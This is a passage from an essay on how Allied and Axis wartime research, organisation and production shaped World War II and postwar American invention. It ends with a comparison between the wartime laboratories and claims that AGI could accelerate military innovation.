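On 3 February 1940 Göring passed on an order from Hitler to stop military research that would not be finished that year or soon afterwards. In the traditional account, the order crippled German technology. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Goering's Big Bungle* claims that it left only about 35 engineers working on jet engines.

Later research suggests the order mattered much less. Pavelec, in *The Jet Race and the Second World War*, says manufacturers regularly ignored both it and a similar 1941 order, which exempted anything Göring permitted. Willy Messerschmitt kept developing the Me 262 throughout. According to von Kroge, the radar company GEMA also defied the order by starting new projects, and it filed more than 100 patent applications in 1940.

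Planned spending also suggests that Germany gave jet development substantial support. According to *The hun is not always ahead of us in secret weapons* (Budrass, 2018), the German air ministry planned in February 1939 to spend about 25 million marks (£2.3 million) on rocket engines and turbojets in 1940 and 1941. Power Jets, Frank Whittle's British jet company, received £1.3 million from the British government between 1939 and the end of 1943. The comparison is somewhat skewed in Germany's favour, since the German figure was a plan and included rockets. But the aircraft company Heinkel alone had 295 people working on jets in April 1941, which is hard to reconcile with a programme reduced to 35 engineers.

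The order probably did more harm to microwave radar, which had no backer like Messerschmitt to protect it. That same month, Göring told developers to concentrate on longer wavelengths. In an interview for Web of Stories, a British radar scientist recalls a German counterpart telling him in the 1970s that Hitler had ordered them to disregard the magnetron. He is remembering a conversation about events thirty years earlier, so the detail about Hitler may be wrong. He also remembers that Britain nearly made a similar mistake in 1940 when, as German troops approached Paris, A. P. Rowe received an order from the highest level to move his staff off centimetre-wave work. If Rowe had carried it out, Britain might also have lost its lead.

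### Scientists in the army

Germany drafted many of its scientists and engineers, then had to recall them. Werner Osenberg, an engineering professor and SS member who became head of planning at the Reich Research Council in June 1943, arranged the return of about 5,000 from active duty. *Werner Osenberg´s Visions of the "Totaleinsatz" of the entire German Research Potential* (Jung, 2017) describes the memoranda Osenberg sent to Hitler and other leaders in 1943, complaining that Germany was making too little use of its research capacity.

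OSRD, by comparison, won almost every deferment it requested through 1942, so its scientists stayed at work. In the second half of the war, the Germans returned to projects that would take years to finish.

Scientists who escaped the draft did not always do research either. The German radar company GEMA had to move many of its qualified people into manufacturing, testing and field support. The Allies also sent scientists to the field, but the Radiation Laboratory was growing fast enough to replace the hundred it lost this way.

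### Dismissal and emigration

On 7 April 1933, nine weeks after taking power, the Nazi government ordered the dismissal of civil servants "not of Aryan descent", including university professors. It extended the dismissals to Austria after annexing it in 1938. Economists have used this purge to measure what scientists contribute, because the government chose its victims by ancestry or politics, not by the quality of their research.

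Waldinger (2009), in *Peer Effects in Science*, assembled data on all the physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938 to test whether those who stayed became less productive after losing colleagues. In later work, he found that they did not. Departments still declined, because the people they hired afterwards were not as good as those they had lost.

Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared the effects of dismissing scientists with those of wartime bombing of university buildings. A 10 percent loss of scientists reduced a department's research output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the damage lasted for decades. A 10 percent loss of buildings reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, and the departments recovered. Losing the most eminent scientists did the most harm. In a summary for LSE, Waldinger adds that the result may not hold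 today because research now relies much more on expensive equipment. It also may not apply to wartime work on radar or rockets, which needed far more equipment than most university research.

The Nazis' dismissals also sent scientists to Germany's enemies. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013), in *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, traced 535 academic chemists in Germany and Austria. The Nazis dismissed 93 of them, or 17 percent, and 26 of these later worked in the United States. The chemists' patents fell into 166 classes of invention. The émigrés had patented in 60 of these, and only other German chemists had patented in the remaining 106. After 1933, patenting by American inventors rose 31 percent more in the émigrés' classes than in the others.

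The émigrés might have chosen fields that were about to grow in the United States anyway. To check this, Moser and colleagues used the fields in which all the dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, when none could have been planning for an American career. This raised the estimated increase to 71 percent, though allowing for existing trends in each field lowers the estimates. Most of the increase came from Americans who were new to these fields, which suggests that the émigrés attracted people to the fields and did not only help those already there.

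These effects are large, but most came too late to matter in the war. The émigrés received fewer than five American patents a year until 1940, and their co-inventors were most active from then until the late 1950s. Patents also provide little information about physicists, whose war work was usually secret.

In physics, the Allies' clearest gain from the Nazi purge of scientists was the atomic bomb. Émigrés such as Hans Bethe, Leo Szilard, Edward Teller and Eugene Wigner were central to the Manhattan Project, and two refugees, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, had written the memorandum on the bomb that Tizard's party took to Washington. Microwave radar owed much less to refugees, since Randall, Boot, Megaw, Loomis and DuBridge were all British or American by birth. The purge therefore helped the Allies most with the bomb, the last of their weapons to arrive, and it does little to explain why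 Germany was slow to respond to radar.

### Nickel, fuel and labour

The jet engine best supports the view that Germany lacked materials rather than ideas. Turbine blades spin in very hot gas, and the alloys that could withstand this for long contained a lot of nickel, which Germany could not spare. Engineers at Junkers redesigned their engine, the Jumo 004, to use as little scarce metal as possible. They made the blades hollow so that air could cool them, which also made the engine lighter.

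These engines wore out after about 25 hours, according to Budrass, and Pavelec says mechanics had to take them apart after only 10. Budrass argues that this mattered less than it seems. In 1942 the average Focke-Wulf 190 fighter on the western front lasted just 25 hours before the air force lost or scrapped it, so an engine built to last 100 hours would have wasted good metal. Junkers also produced enough spares to replace the engines on schedule.

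In *Making Jet Engines in World War II*, Giffard describes Germany's Jumo 004 jet engine as a product of desperation. Her reply to Budrass, *What is technical success?* (2018), argues that Germany adopted jets largely because they were a simpler and cheaper substitute for advanced piston engines, and that it would have kept to piston engines if it could have afforded them. A Jumo 004 took about 700 hours to build, while some piston engines took 3,000. She also argues that Germany designed the engines so that concentration camp prisoners could make them, and knowingly gave up reliability and safety. Budrass argues instead that the air ministry wanted jets for their speed, and accepted a large drop in output while Junkers retooled. He agrees that slave workers built the engines, and that thousands had died digging the underground factories.

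Accounts of German jet development disagree more about motives than about constraints, and they agree that German engineers spent years designing around shortages that British engineers did not have. By the end of the war Germany had built almost 6,500 jet engines and Britain about 745, yet Giffard finds that Britain had more and better designs ready for production because it had the resources to pursue many projects, including many that failed. Germany had also lost its early lead in the air. Heinkel flew the world's first jet aircraft in August 1939, almost 21 months before Britain flew one, but the two countries' jet fighters entered combat within days of each other in the summer of 1944.

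German jets also had trouble getting fuel. They could burn diesel, and Pavelec cites American investigators who found plenty of it in Germany after the war. But it was often in the wrong place because Allied fighters had destroyed the trains needed to move it.

Scarce labour also discouraged design changes. Workers get faster as they repeat a task, so a factory that switches to a new design loses output until they have learned it. Budrass finds that German aircraft makers therefore introduced a new design only if it barely disturbed production or was strikingly better. Similarly, a joint study by the army and the armaments ministry in January 1944 stressed the need to limit the number of weapons in manufacture, according to Panzerworld's *1944 Arms Review*. Limiting new designs was sensible for a country that needed every gun it could make, but it ruled out the steady small improvements that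 the Radiation Laboratory and its manufacturers could provide.

### Bombing

Bombing added delays that no organization could have avoided. In December 1943 the U-boat command postponed a planned increase in its new homing torpedoes by about six weeks because essential parts came from areas exposed to air attack, according to U-boat Archive's *F.d.U./B.d.U.'S War Log*. It still expected to supply four to each Atlantic boat in the meantime.

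Research groups also lost time when they had to move. Mathematicians from Aachen, for example, ended up in a village in Upper Swabia. But heavy bombing began only in 1942 and 1943, after Germany had neglected microwaves and drafted its engineers. The bombing helps explain why the Type XXI submarine and the jets came late, but it hardly explains why the navy misunderstood the radar that the Allies were using to find its U-boats.

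### Japan

Japan began with a lead in the magnetron, the most important part of microwave radar. Kinjiro Okabe improved the magnetron in the late 1920s by splitting its metal cylinder into segments, which let it produce much shorter waves. His teacher, Hidetsugu Yagi, gave his name to the directional antenna later used on rooftops around the world. Nakajima's cavity magnetron of 1939 came out of joint work by the Japan Radio Company and the navy's research institute, where his brother, Yoji Ito, was a leading radio scientist.

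The Japanese navy did not begin serious work on pulsed radar until 1941, when Ito visited Germany and learned how far the Europeans had got. It tested a 10-centimetre set on the battleship *Hyuga* in May 1942, but the set was weak and unreliable, and the navy did not fit it widely until 1944. Japan had the magnetron before Britain and a working shipboard radar within three years, but gained little because it lacked the thousands of engineers who turned the magnetron into a hundred American systems.

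The Japanese army and navy made the shortage of engineers worse by running separate radar programmes that shared little. They even researched the atomic bomb separately, the army in Tokyo and the navy in Kyoto. *Wartime Nuclear Weapons Research in Germany and Japan* (Grunden, Walker and Yamazaki, 2005) compares this work with Germany's, which also failed to produce a weapon.

Civilian scientists had little influence on the Japanese army or navy. When Japanese troops captured Singapore in 1942, they found repeated references to a "Yagi" antenna in a British technician's notes and asked a prisoner what the word meant. It was the name of the Japanese engineer Hidetsugu Yagi. The government created a Board of Technology that year to coordinate research, but the army and navy kept control of their own projects. Yagi took charge of the board only in December 1944, when American submarines had already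 cut off most of Japan's imports.

Germany and Japan also helped each other far less than Britain and the United States did. They had some contact. A German radar engineer told the Allied investigators of CIOS about his dealings with Ito, a liaison officer between the two navies. But distance made exchange slow, and submarines had to carry much of it. Britain had given the United States the magnetron for free, whereas in late 1944 Junkers charged Japan 20 million marks for a licence to build the Jumo 004, more than the engine had cost to develop.

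### Organization or resources?

Shortages do not seem to have been the main cause of slow German adaptation, because in radar Germany adapted faster as it ran out of materials. It countered 3-centimetre radar in 1944 much sooner than it had countered 10-centimetre radar, and the easier task only partly explains the difference. In 1943 the navy had lost months to wrong theories, a delay that more copper or nickel would not have prevented.

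Germany's jet program, by contrast, was well organized. The air ministry funded it early, the leading aircraft designers wanted jets, and rival companies cooperated. When vibration threatened the Junkers engine in late 1943, an engineer from Heinkel's project solved the problem. Better organization could have improved little, yet the engine still lasted only 25 hours.

Organization therefore better explains the Allied advantage in countermeasures and tactics, while resources better explain the advantage in large new weapons. Germany could have narrowed the Allied lead in adapting by linking its scientists to its U-boat crews in 1941, but it would still have struggled to field new weapons in useful numbers.

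A poor state arguably needs good organization more than a rich one does, because it has less money to spend on projects that fail. A state that can pay for only two methods, each with a 30 percent chance of working, has a 51 percent chance that at least one succeeds, compared with 83 percent for a state that can pay for five. Better judgement in choosing the two would help, but it would have to be very good to make up the difference. Wealth therefore contributes directly to innovation as well as to production, so the Allies' advantages in wealth and organization are hard to separate.

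Germany sometimes chose its research priorities well. In June 1942 it decided against an all-out effort to build an atomic bomb because, according to the essay *Are you really in a race?*, the work would take three or four years and armaments production needed the materials and workers. This was the right decision on military grounds, since Germany surrendered less than three years later.

### The V-2 as a choice

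The V-2 was an engineering success. It flew faster than sound, and no defence could stop it in flight. But it carried only about a ton of explosive and often missed its target by miles. The roughly 3,000 that Germany fired delivered about 3,000 tons of explosive, or 3 percent of the weight of bombs that the Allies dropped on V-1 targets alone. The SS forced prisoners in the Mittelbau-Dora camps to build the rockets, and roughly 20,000 prisoners died there, several times the number of people the rockets killed.

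Maier notes that historians usually treat the V-2 programme as the German counterpart of the Manhattan Project and conclude that it mainly used up resources and specialists that other work needed. He also gives the case against this verdict. The historian Gerhard Weinberg has shown that German leaders expected the V-weapons to decide the war, and attributes their failure to the way the war went. The Allies evidently saw promise in the technology too, since they competed to hire its developers.

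Weinberg's point explains why the leaders backed the rocket, but it doesn't justify the choice. Long-range missiles became decisive weapons only when they could carry nuclear warheads, and Germany had given up on those in 1942. The leaders could easily have calculated, from the warhead size in the V-2's design, how many rockets it would take to match a single large bombing raid.

The Type XXI submarine was a better choice that Germany made too late. Its streamlined hull held far more batteries than earlier U-boats carried, so it could travel fast underwater, where radar could not detect it at any wavelength. German designers had spent years on a submarine with a new kind of turbine that ran on hydrogen peroxide. They did not approve the simpler plan of filling a similar hull with ordinary batteries until 1943. Germany commissioned more than a hundred of these boats, but the first combat patrol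 began only eight days before the surrender.

The United States made a comparable bet on the atomic bomb, which also came too late for the war against Germany, but it could afford to develop radar, fuzes and penicillin at the same time.

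## How much did organized research add to victory and to later invention?

Read literally, Bush's statement that the new weapons "determined the outcome" of the war means that the Allies would not have won without them. A more modest reading is that research helped the Allies win sooner and lose fewer people. Modern scholars mostly make claims close to the modest reading. In *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19*, Gross and Sampat (2021) call innovation "crucial to a resolution" of the war. In the Harvard Gazette's *U.S. innovation ecosystem is envy of world. Here's how it got started* (2025), Gross says that the research partnership helped to win it.

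It is hard to doubt that organized research helped the Allies win, given the U-boats' losses to 10-centimetre radar and the defeat of the V-1. But there is a strong alternative to the claim that research won the war, which is that the Allies won because they were richer and built more.

### The production argument

Harrison (1998), in *The economics of World War II*, divides the war into two periods. Until about the end of 1941, Germany and Japan defeated richer opponents through surprise, speed and skill. When this failed to end the war, the size of each side's economy began to matter. In 1938 the future Allied great powers had 2.4 times the output of the Axis powers. The ratio fell to 2 in 1941, after Germany had conquered France, and rose to 3.3 in 1944. Most of that rise came from the United States, whose real output grew by 72 percent between 1940 and 1945, according to CEPR's *The Economics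 of the Second World War*.

The Allied lead in weapons was often larger still. These totals come from Harrison (2004), in *Why the Rich Won*.

| Wartime production | Allies | Axis | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combat aircraft | 370,000 | 144,000 | 2.6 |
| Guns | 1,357,000 | 462,000 | 2.9 |
| Tanks and other armoured vehicles | 216,000 | 51,000 | 4.3 |
| Major naval vessels | 8,999 | 1,734 | 5.2 |
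| Ballistic missiles | 0 | Up to 6,000 | – |
| Atomic bombs | 4 | 0 | – |

Harrison also thinks that the Allies could not make better guns, ships or aircraft than the Axis, only more of them. He rates most German weapons above their American equivalents. If he is right, the Allies did not win by designing better versions of the standard weapons. But his totals cannot test the claim about innovation, because they count a bomber with microwave radar the same as one without it and leave out the decision to sail larger convoys.

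The First World War gives the production argument some independent support. The main Allied powers had 1.8 times the output of Germany and Austria-Hungary in 1914 and 2.5 times in 1918, after the United States had replaced Russia. They won without any research organization on the scale of OSRD. Two wars are a very small sample, but they suggest that a rich alliance can win a long war without a large research effort.

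In *Why the Allies Won* (1995), the historian Richard Overy accepts that resources mattered but denies that they made victory certain. Harrison quotes his remark that "no rational man in early 1942" would have guessed how the war would end. Overy attributes the victory to several causes, including the campaigns at sea and in the air, the Soviet recovery, technology, leadership and morale. On this view, research could have been necessary but not sufficient, and the same could be true of several other factors.

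The historian of technology David Edgerton argues in *Warfare State* (2006) that historians of British war science have paid too much attention to a few academics who joined the war effort, such as Blackett and Tizard. They have neglected the much larger number of engineers and scientists who already worked for the armed services, the supply ministries and the arms companies. Randall and Boot, for example, are famous for the magnetron, but Megaw's group at an industrial laboratory made it fit for service. Edgerton's point also weakens the contrast between science and production, because many of the same firms supplied both.

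### The war in the air and at sea

The case that research helped win the war looks stronger if the war was decided mainly in the air and at sea, where most of the new devices went, as the historian Phillips Payson O'Brien argues it was. In a column for VoxEU, he points out that tanks usually made up between 5 and 10 percent of German arms production, while aircraft made up half or more. The German tanks lost at Kursk, often described as the greatest tank battle of the war, were worth about 0.2 percent of a year's output.

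In *How the War Was Won*, O'Brien counts equipment that never reached a battle as well as equipment lost in one. Bombing and blockade kept materials from factories, and inexperienced pilots crashed new aircraft on the way to the front. He estimates that the Allies destroyed more than half of the Axis powers' equipment before it reached the traditional battlefield.

In *World War II*, Harrison (2015) reviews O'Brien's book and finds much of it convincing. By his figures, air and naval weapons took 83 percent of Japan's arms spending in 1943 or 1944, 74 percent of the United States', 65 percent of Germany's and of Britain's, and 33 percent of the Soviet Union's. But he thinks O'Brien goes too far in calling the eastern front incidental. He points out that Germany lost 800,000 men at Stalingrad as well as tanks and guns, that the Allies still had to occupy enemy territory, and that a Soviet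 defeat would have made the air and sea war much harder.

Research made air and sea forces more effective, but factories first had to supply the ships and aircraft. O'Brien's argument therefore supports the case for research less than it first seems to.

### The Soviet Union

The Soviet Union did most of the land fighting against Germany with little that resembled OSRD. It had able weapons designers and scientists but no comparable network of university contracts. Its factories concentrated on a few basic designs, such as the T-34 tank, and kept simplifying them so that each unit took less work to build.

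The Soviet Union also had no great economic advantage. Harrison estimates that Soviet and German output were roughly equal before the war, and that the invasion gave Germany a substantial lead in 1942. Soviet income per head was only 40 percent of the German level. Poor countries under heavy attack usually collapsed, as Russia had in the First World War, but the Soviet government moved 44 percent of national output from civilian to military use in two years, a larger shift than any other great power made in that time.

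The Soviet Union won its campaigns without a major civilian research agency or the margin of wealth that Britain and the United States enjoyed. Victory on land therefore did not require such an agency, and wealth alone does not explain the result. Harrison attributes the Soviet victory to coercion, central planning, national feeling and a system that kept food moving to the towns.

The Soviet Union did improve its weapons. In 1941 the Germans met Soviet tanks better than their own, and they responded with new models that by 1943 were better than the existing Soviet ones. Soviet designers then had to catch up. Both sides were adapting under pressure, as in the radar contest, but here the adapting was mostly done by designers working on one kind of machine.

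The Soviet Union also benefited from Allied science. The United States sent it advanced equipment, and by the summer of 1943 Germany was using most of its fighters to defend its own cities. The Allied bombers that drew those fighters away from the eastern front relied on radar and navigation systems from British and American laboratories. Nobody knows how the Red Army would have done against the whole German air force.

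### Why wealth and invention are hard to separate

Rich countries can afford both laboratories and factories, so research and production tend to rise together. The United States led the world in output and also had Bell Telephone Laboratories, MIT and thousands of trained physicists. If the country with more of both wins, its victory does not show which one mattered. A statistical comparison of six or seven great powers could not separate the effects of research and production, because there are too few countries and they differ in too many other ways.

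Even with perfect data, historians could not assign research a fixed share of the credit. Suppose an air force's effect is the number of aircraft multiplied by the effectiveness of each one. If production triples the number and research doubles the effectiveness, the total effect is six times the original. Without the research, it would be three times the original, a loss of half. Without the extra production, it would be twice the original, a loss of two-thirds. The losses add up to more than 100 percent because each improvement makes the other more valuable.

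The balance also depends on the kind of fighting. In 1916 the engineer Frederick Lanchester published a simple model of battles in which every unit can fire at any enemy unit. In this model, a side's strength is the effectiveness of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. A side with three times as many tanks can therefore match an enemy whose tanks are nine times as effective. In the search for submarines, however, the number of sightings is proportional to both the sweep rate and the hours flown, so doubling the sweep rate adds as many sightings as doubling the hours. Real battles fit neither rule exactly, but the difference helps to explain why research seems to have mattered more over the Atlantic than on the Russian steppe.

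Studying changes within a single campaign can help separate the effect of research from that of Allied wealth. In the spring of 1943, aircraft over the Bay of Biscay began to find many more U-boats, and the Allies' wealth did not grow fast enough to explain the change. Such evidence can show that a device worked, but not how much it affected the outcome of the whole war.

### What $536 million does and does not measure

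The United States spent roughly $300 billion on the war, so OSRD's $536 million was less than 0.2 percent of the total. This small share does not prove that research was an extraordinary bargain, as people sometimes claim, or that it was a minor part of the war, as a sceptic could argue, because inexpensive projects could succeed or fail. Admiral Lockwood's test of torpedoes with a fishing net cost almost nothing and exposed a fault that had been saving Japanese ships. The attempt to make penicillin synthetically was also cheap by the standards of the war, but it produced no usable supply.

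Economists reason that a sensible government tries to get the same benefit from the last dollar spent on each use. Harrison applies this reasoning to ships, aircraft and infantry, and concludes that no one of them was decisive. It also applies to research. The first million dollars for OSRD in 1940 achieved a great deal, but an extra million in 1944 might have achieved little because most of the leading physicists were already at work. Total spending is therefore a poor measure of total benefit.

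The $536 million also leaves out most of what it took to turn research into weapons:

- The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion. Adding it raises the share of war spending to about 0.8 percent.
- The American military bought more than $3 billion worth of radar. Adding that as well brings the share to about 1.8 percent.
- The armed services and private companies paid for research of their own.
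- Britain had paid for the early work on the magnetron and on air defence radar.
- The scientists themselves were scarcer than their salaries suggest. A physicist who worked on radar could not work on anything else, and OSRD's accounts show only what he was paid.

Even with these additions, the research effort made up only about 2 percent of the war economy. The Allies could field the results only because the rest of that economy paid for the ships, aircraft and crews that used them.

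### Replaying the U-boat war

McCue tried to measure how much difference individual changes made by simulating the U-boat campaign from January 1942 to January 1944. Each month, his model moves U-boats between the Atlantic, the Bay of Biscay and the repair yards in France, and removes those that are sunk. He based as many of the rates as he could on known facts, such as the yards' repair capacity, which he put at 40 boats a month. Under historical conditions, the U-boats in the model sink 1,703 merchant ships, compared with about 1,650 in the actual campaign.

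He then changed one condition at a time. The figures for Naxos and for crossing on the surface come from an extended version of the model, which starts from 1,707 ships.

| Change | Merchant ships sunk, compared with the model's normal result |
|---|---|
| Germany has twice as many submarine tankers | +347 |
| Germany has Type XXI submarines from the start | +254 |
| French yards can repair twice as many U-boats | +156 |
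| No air patrols over the Bay, so U-boats cross on the surface | +145 |
| U-boats cross on the surface despite the patrols | +115 |
| No surface escorts for convoys | +80 |
| No air patrols over the Bay, but U-boats still cross mostly submerged | +26 |
| Germany introduces Naxos in April 1943 instead of October | +7 |
| U-boats search for convoys separately instead of in groups | −156 |
| Germany has no submarine tankers | −484 |

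The six months that the German navy lost over 10-centimetre radar made a difference of only seven ships, although the delay looks serious in the history of the radar contest. Refuelling and repairs mattered far more, which McCue calls "the dominance of the mundane". A tanker gave about ten U-boats an extra month each in the Atlantic. It also kept them out of the French yards, where a growing number of boats were waiting for repairs.

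The simulation also shows that the Bay patrols helped mainly by forcing U-boats to submerge, which delayed their arrival at the convoys and shortened their stay. Without the patrols, the Allies would have lost only 26 more ships if U-boats had kept submerging, but 145 more if they had crossed the Bay on the surface. McCue estimates that one shipload could supply a division of 10,000 men for ten days, so 145 shiploads could have supplied one division for about four years. American yards built about 2,700 Liberty ships, the standard wartime freighter, so they could have replaced the lost ships, though not their crews and cargoes.

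New hardware also made a difference in these results. The Type XXI submarine produces the second-largest increase in the table, and that figure may be too low, because McCue gives the boat a safer and faster passage but no greater ability to sink ships. Naxos was a poor receiver, so having it earlier could not help much. McCue did not simulate a war in which the Allies never had 10-centimetre radar, which would be a better test of what the Radiation Laboratory contributed.

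The figure for convoy escorts is almost certainly much too low. In the simulation without escorts, U-boats survive longer but sink only 344 ships in convoy, compared with about 320 in reality. Unprotected convoys would surely have lost far more ships in each attack, given how much losses rose in convoys with fewer escorts.

Sinking the tankers also depended on organized intellectual work. The Allies found them largely by decoding German messages, though OSRD did not run the codebreaking. McCue's simulation is therefore evidence against the idea that the latest detector decided the campaign, but much weaker evidence against the wider claim that organized thinking helped to win it.

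### Later invention in the United States

The research effort may also have made Americans more inventive after the war. The best evidence comes from *America, Jump-started* (2020), in which Gross and Sampat collected the records of all 2,254 OSRD contracts they could find, identified 3,137 patented inventions that the wartime programme had paid for, and linked them to American patents granted between 1920 and 1979. At the height of the war, the government was paying for the research behind nearly one in eight American patents, more than five times the share before the war.

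Their basic unit is a "cluster", meaning one field of technology in one county, such as communications in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, home of MIT and Harvard. For each cluster, they calculated the share of patents filed from 1941 to 1948 that came from OSRD's research, then tested whether clusters with a higher share grew faster afterwards.

OSRD did not choose its contractors at random, so the places it favoured might have grown quickly anyway. Gross and Sampat compare prewar trends and find that the favoured clusters already produced more patents but were not growing any faster than others. They grew faster only after the war. A cluster with twice the OSRD share of another had about 20 percent more patents by 1960 and 30 percent more by 1970, relative to their prewar levels. The most heavily funded quarter of clusters had gained about 60 percent relative to clusters with no OSRD patents.

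Middlesex County is the extreme case. Its communications patents rose almost thirtyfold during the war, fell nearly to their prewar level when it ended, and then grew rapidly in the 1950s. By 1965 they were more than ten times the prewar number.

Gross and Sampat tested several explanations for this delayed growth:

- Most of it did not come from patents that cited OSRD inventions, or from the firms that had held OSRD contracts.
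- Continued government money did not explain it, because clusters with little postwar government funding grew by a similar amount.
- Much of it came from new firms and from firms that moved into the area or the field. Patenting also became less concentrated in the largest firm.

Gross and Sampat conclude that the wartime work brought together enough skilled people, firms and knowledge to attract more of each. The published version of their paper, *America, Jump-Started* (2023), finds that the effects lasted until at least the 1970s. In 1980, counties that had produced OSRD patents in a branch of electronics also had roughly 90 percent more employment in that branch than counties that had not, although there are no prewar figures for comparison.

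Some of the growth found in the patent study may be invention that moved from one place to another. Suppose two counties each produce 100 patents, and then enough inventors move from the second to the first to change the counts to 125 and 75. The first county is now 67 percent ahead, but the two together produce no more patents than before. Gross and Sampat find signs of such movement, since patenting declined in lightly funded clusters after the war.

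A comparison with other countries partly answers this objection. In the fields that OSRD had funded most heavily, patenting grew over 40 percent more in the United States than in Britain and France, which people moving between American counties cannot explain. But American inventors seem to have lost a little ground to foreigners in the fields OSRD had funded least, so the difference may reflect a change in what they invented more than an increase in how much. Britain and France had also suffered much more from the war, which may explain part of the difference.

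The benefits were uneven too, appearing only in the 5 percent of counties that had been the most inventive in the 1930s. Electrical technology accounts for most of the effect. Senator Kilgore had warned that concentrating contracts in elite institutions would concentrate later gains, and the study's findings largely support him. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *The roots of US innovation clusters* (2024), Sampat says such programmes can worsen regional inequality even when they promote innovation.

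### Medical research

OSRD's medical programme was much smaller but had a similar lasting effect. *The Therapeutic Consequences of the War* (Gross and Sampat, 2025) reports that it consisted of 590 contracts worth about $21 million. This was about 5 percent of OSRD's spending and roughly the cost of four hours of military operations.

NBER's *Long-Term Effects of the US Medical Research Effort During World War II* (2025) summarizes a study in which researchers sorted 5.5 million scientific publications from 1930 to 1970 by subject and compared the subjects that OSRD had funded with the rest. In funded subjects that had been less developed before the war, publications rose by almost 100 percent relative to other subjects by the early 1950s and were still about 60 percent higher in 1970. In funded subjects that were already established, the increase peaked at around 40 percent in 1946 and then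 mostly faded.

Researchers published almost nothing on penicillin before the war, about 450 papers a year at the wartime peak, and still about 150 a year afterwards. Research on malaria drugs, by contrast, rose during the war and then declined, even though chloroquine came into wide use soon afterwards.

Industry also benefited. In the 1950s, one or two more new drugs a year appeared in each drug category that OSRD had worked on than in other categories. Gross and Sampat attribute this to what the wartime projects left behind, including research tools, promising compounds, trained staff and links between companies and universities. Applied work had also raised basic questions that scientists went on to study, contrary to the usual picture in which basic science comes first.

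The programme's effect on the war itself is harder to judge. The ratio of American servicemen's deaths from disease to deaths from injury fell from 1.02 in the First World War to 0.07 in the Second, but OSRD cannot take credit for all of this fall. The influenza pandemic of 1918 made the first figure unusually high, and combat killed more than five times as many Americans in the Second World War, which would have lowered the ratio even if disease had been just as deadly. Doctors also had sulfa drugs, the first widely effective medicines against bacteria, before OSRD existed. Gross and Sampat call the programme's wartime record mixed.

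### Growth after the war and advantage during it

In these studies, patenting in OSRD's clusters fell when the war ended. New firms, trained workers and postwar markets produced the big gains ten to twenty-five years later, too late to help Allied forces during the war. The studies therefore don't show that an early lead in research keeps growing until a rival can no longer catch up.

Wartime research built on itself to some extent, as when the Radiation Laboratory reused parts of one radar in the next. But even a strong effect of this kind takes time to matter. If a laboratory's first project takes 24 months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, the first three take about 65 months instead of 72. The laboratory saves seven months over more than five years, which is longer than the United States was at war.

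The supply of scientists also limited growth, because advances in radar did not increase the number of physicists. The enemy was learning from experience too, as the quick German response to 3-centimetre radar showed, and this reduced the lead the Allies gained from their own experience.

The United States gained new industries from its wartime research, but other countries could also use much of the new knowledge after the war. Harrison finds that output per head grew faster in its former enemies West Germany, Italy and Japan than in the United States between 1950 and 1973, partly because they had so much to rebuild. By the late 1980s all three had reached 70 to 80 percent of the American level.

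## How close a precedent is it for AI that produces military innovations?

The supply of good physicists limited Allied research for most of the war. AGI would loosen that limit, because anyone who built one system that could do a scientist's work could run as many copies as their computers allowed. Several writers infer that the state with the first AGI would gain a lead in military technology, even if it never connected the system to a weapon.

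### The claim and its sources

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at an AI company, made an early and very strong version of the argument in 2024, in the *Situational Awareness* chapter "The Free World Must Prevail". He expects AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence, AI much smarter than any human. Billions of automated scientists and engineers would then work day and night, and could fit a century of military progress into less than ten years. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which he credits the American-led coalition with a 20-to-30-year technological lead. The coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. He also calls superintelligence the most powerful weapon ever developed, but the argument about automated scientists doesn't depend on that.

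Jim Mitre of RAND, an American research organization, made a narrower claim to a Senate subcommittee in March 2025. His testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre 2025), draws on a paper he wrote with Joel Predd and warns that AGI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon". His example is software so good at finding flaws in an enemy's computer defences that one attack would leave the enemy unable to reply in kind. Mitre treats slower changes in the balance of power as a separate problem. He says the history of military innovation suggests that, in those changes, adopting a technology matters more than discovering it first.

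The clearest example comes from Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, a paper from the AI company OpenAI. They imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster. By 2040 the field would then have made a century of progress, reaching the level otherwise expected in 2130. The US Navy plans twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles, and their value depends on being hard to find. Before the last of them was first deployed, the science would already be fifty years past the level otherwise expected at the end of that submarine's service life. Pruet and colleagues offer this as an illustration and do not predict dates.

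These writers make little use of the wartime laboratories. Pruet and colleagues cite Bush's 1945 report on postwar science, but suggest the early Cold War as the closest parallel. In *The Project*, a companion essay from Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner takes the Manhattan Project as his model. He discusses the slow uranium committee of 1939 and the Quebec Agreement, under which Britain and the United States pooled their atomic work. He mentions radar only in passing, as a military technology that later had civilian uses, and leaves out OSRD and operations research. In his testimony, Mitre uses the nuclear arms race as his comparison.

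The atomic bomb is an odd precedent for AI that produces military innovations, because it was a single superior weapon that arrived at the end of the war. AI that produced a stream of new devices, each countering the enemy's last move, would look much more like the work of the Radiation Laboratory and the operations research groups.

### Point by point

| Condition | Allied research, 1940–45 | AGI |
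|---|---|---|
| Number of researchers | Thousands, with most of the best physicists already at work by late 1941 | As many copies as the available computers can run |
| Speed of research | Weeks or months for a first working model | Perhaps many times faster, especially where a computer can check the answer |
| Combat data | Plentiful, from years of fighting | Scarce in peacetime, and mostly secret |
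| Testing | Firing ranges, aircraft and ships | The same for hardware, much quicker for software |
| Factories | Already converting to war production | Ordinary factories at first, possibly robotic ones later |
| Training | Weeks or months for a new device | Similar wherever people operate the device |
| Secrecy | The enemy could capture a set and study it | A rival could steal the AI itself or rediscover its results |
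| Diffusion to rivals | Slow, because copying a device meant manufacturing it | Fast for anything that a rival can copy as a file |
| The opponent | Able scientists with weak links to the forces | Possibly a state with similar AI |

The biggest difference is the number of researchers available. Mitre asks what the government would do if a company could supply the equivalent of a million programmers, each in the top 1 percent, on demand. OSRD could not have hired that many physicists, however much it paid.

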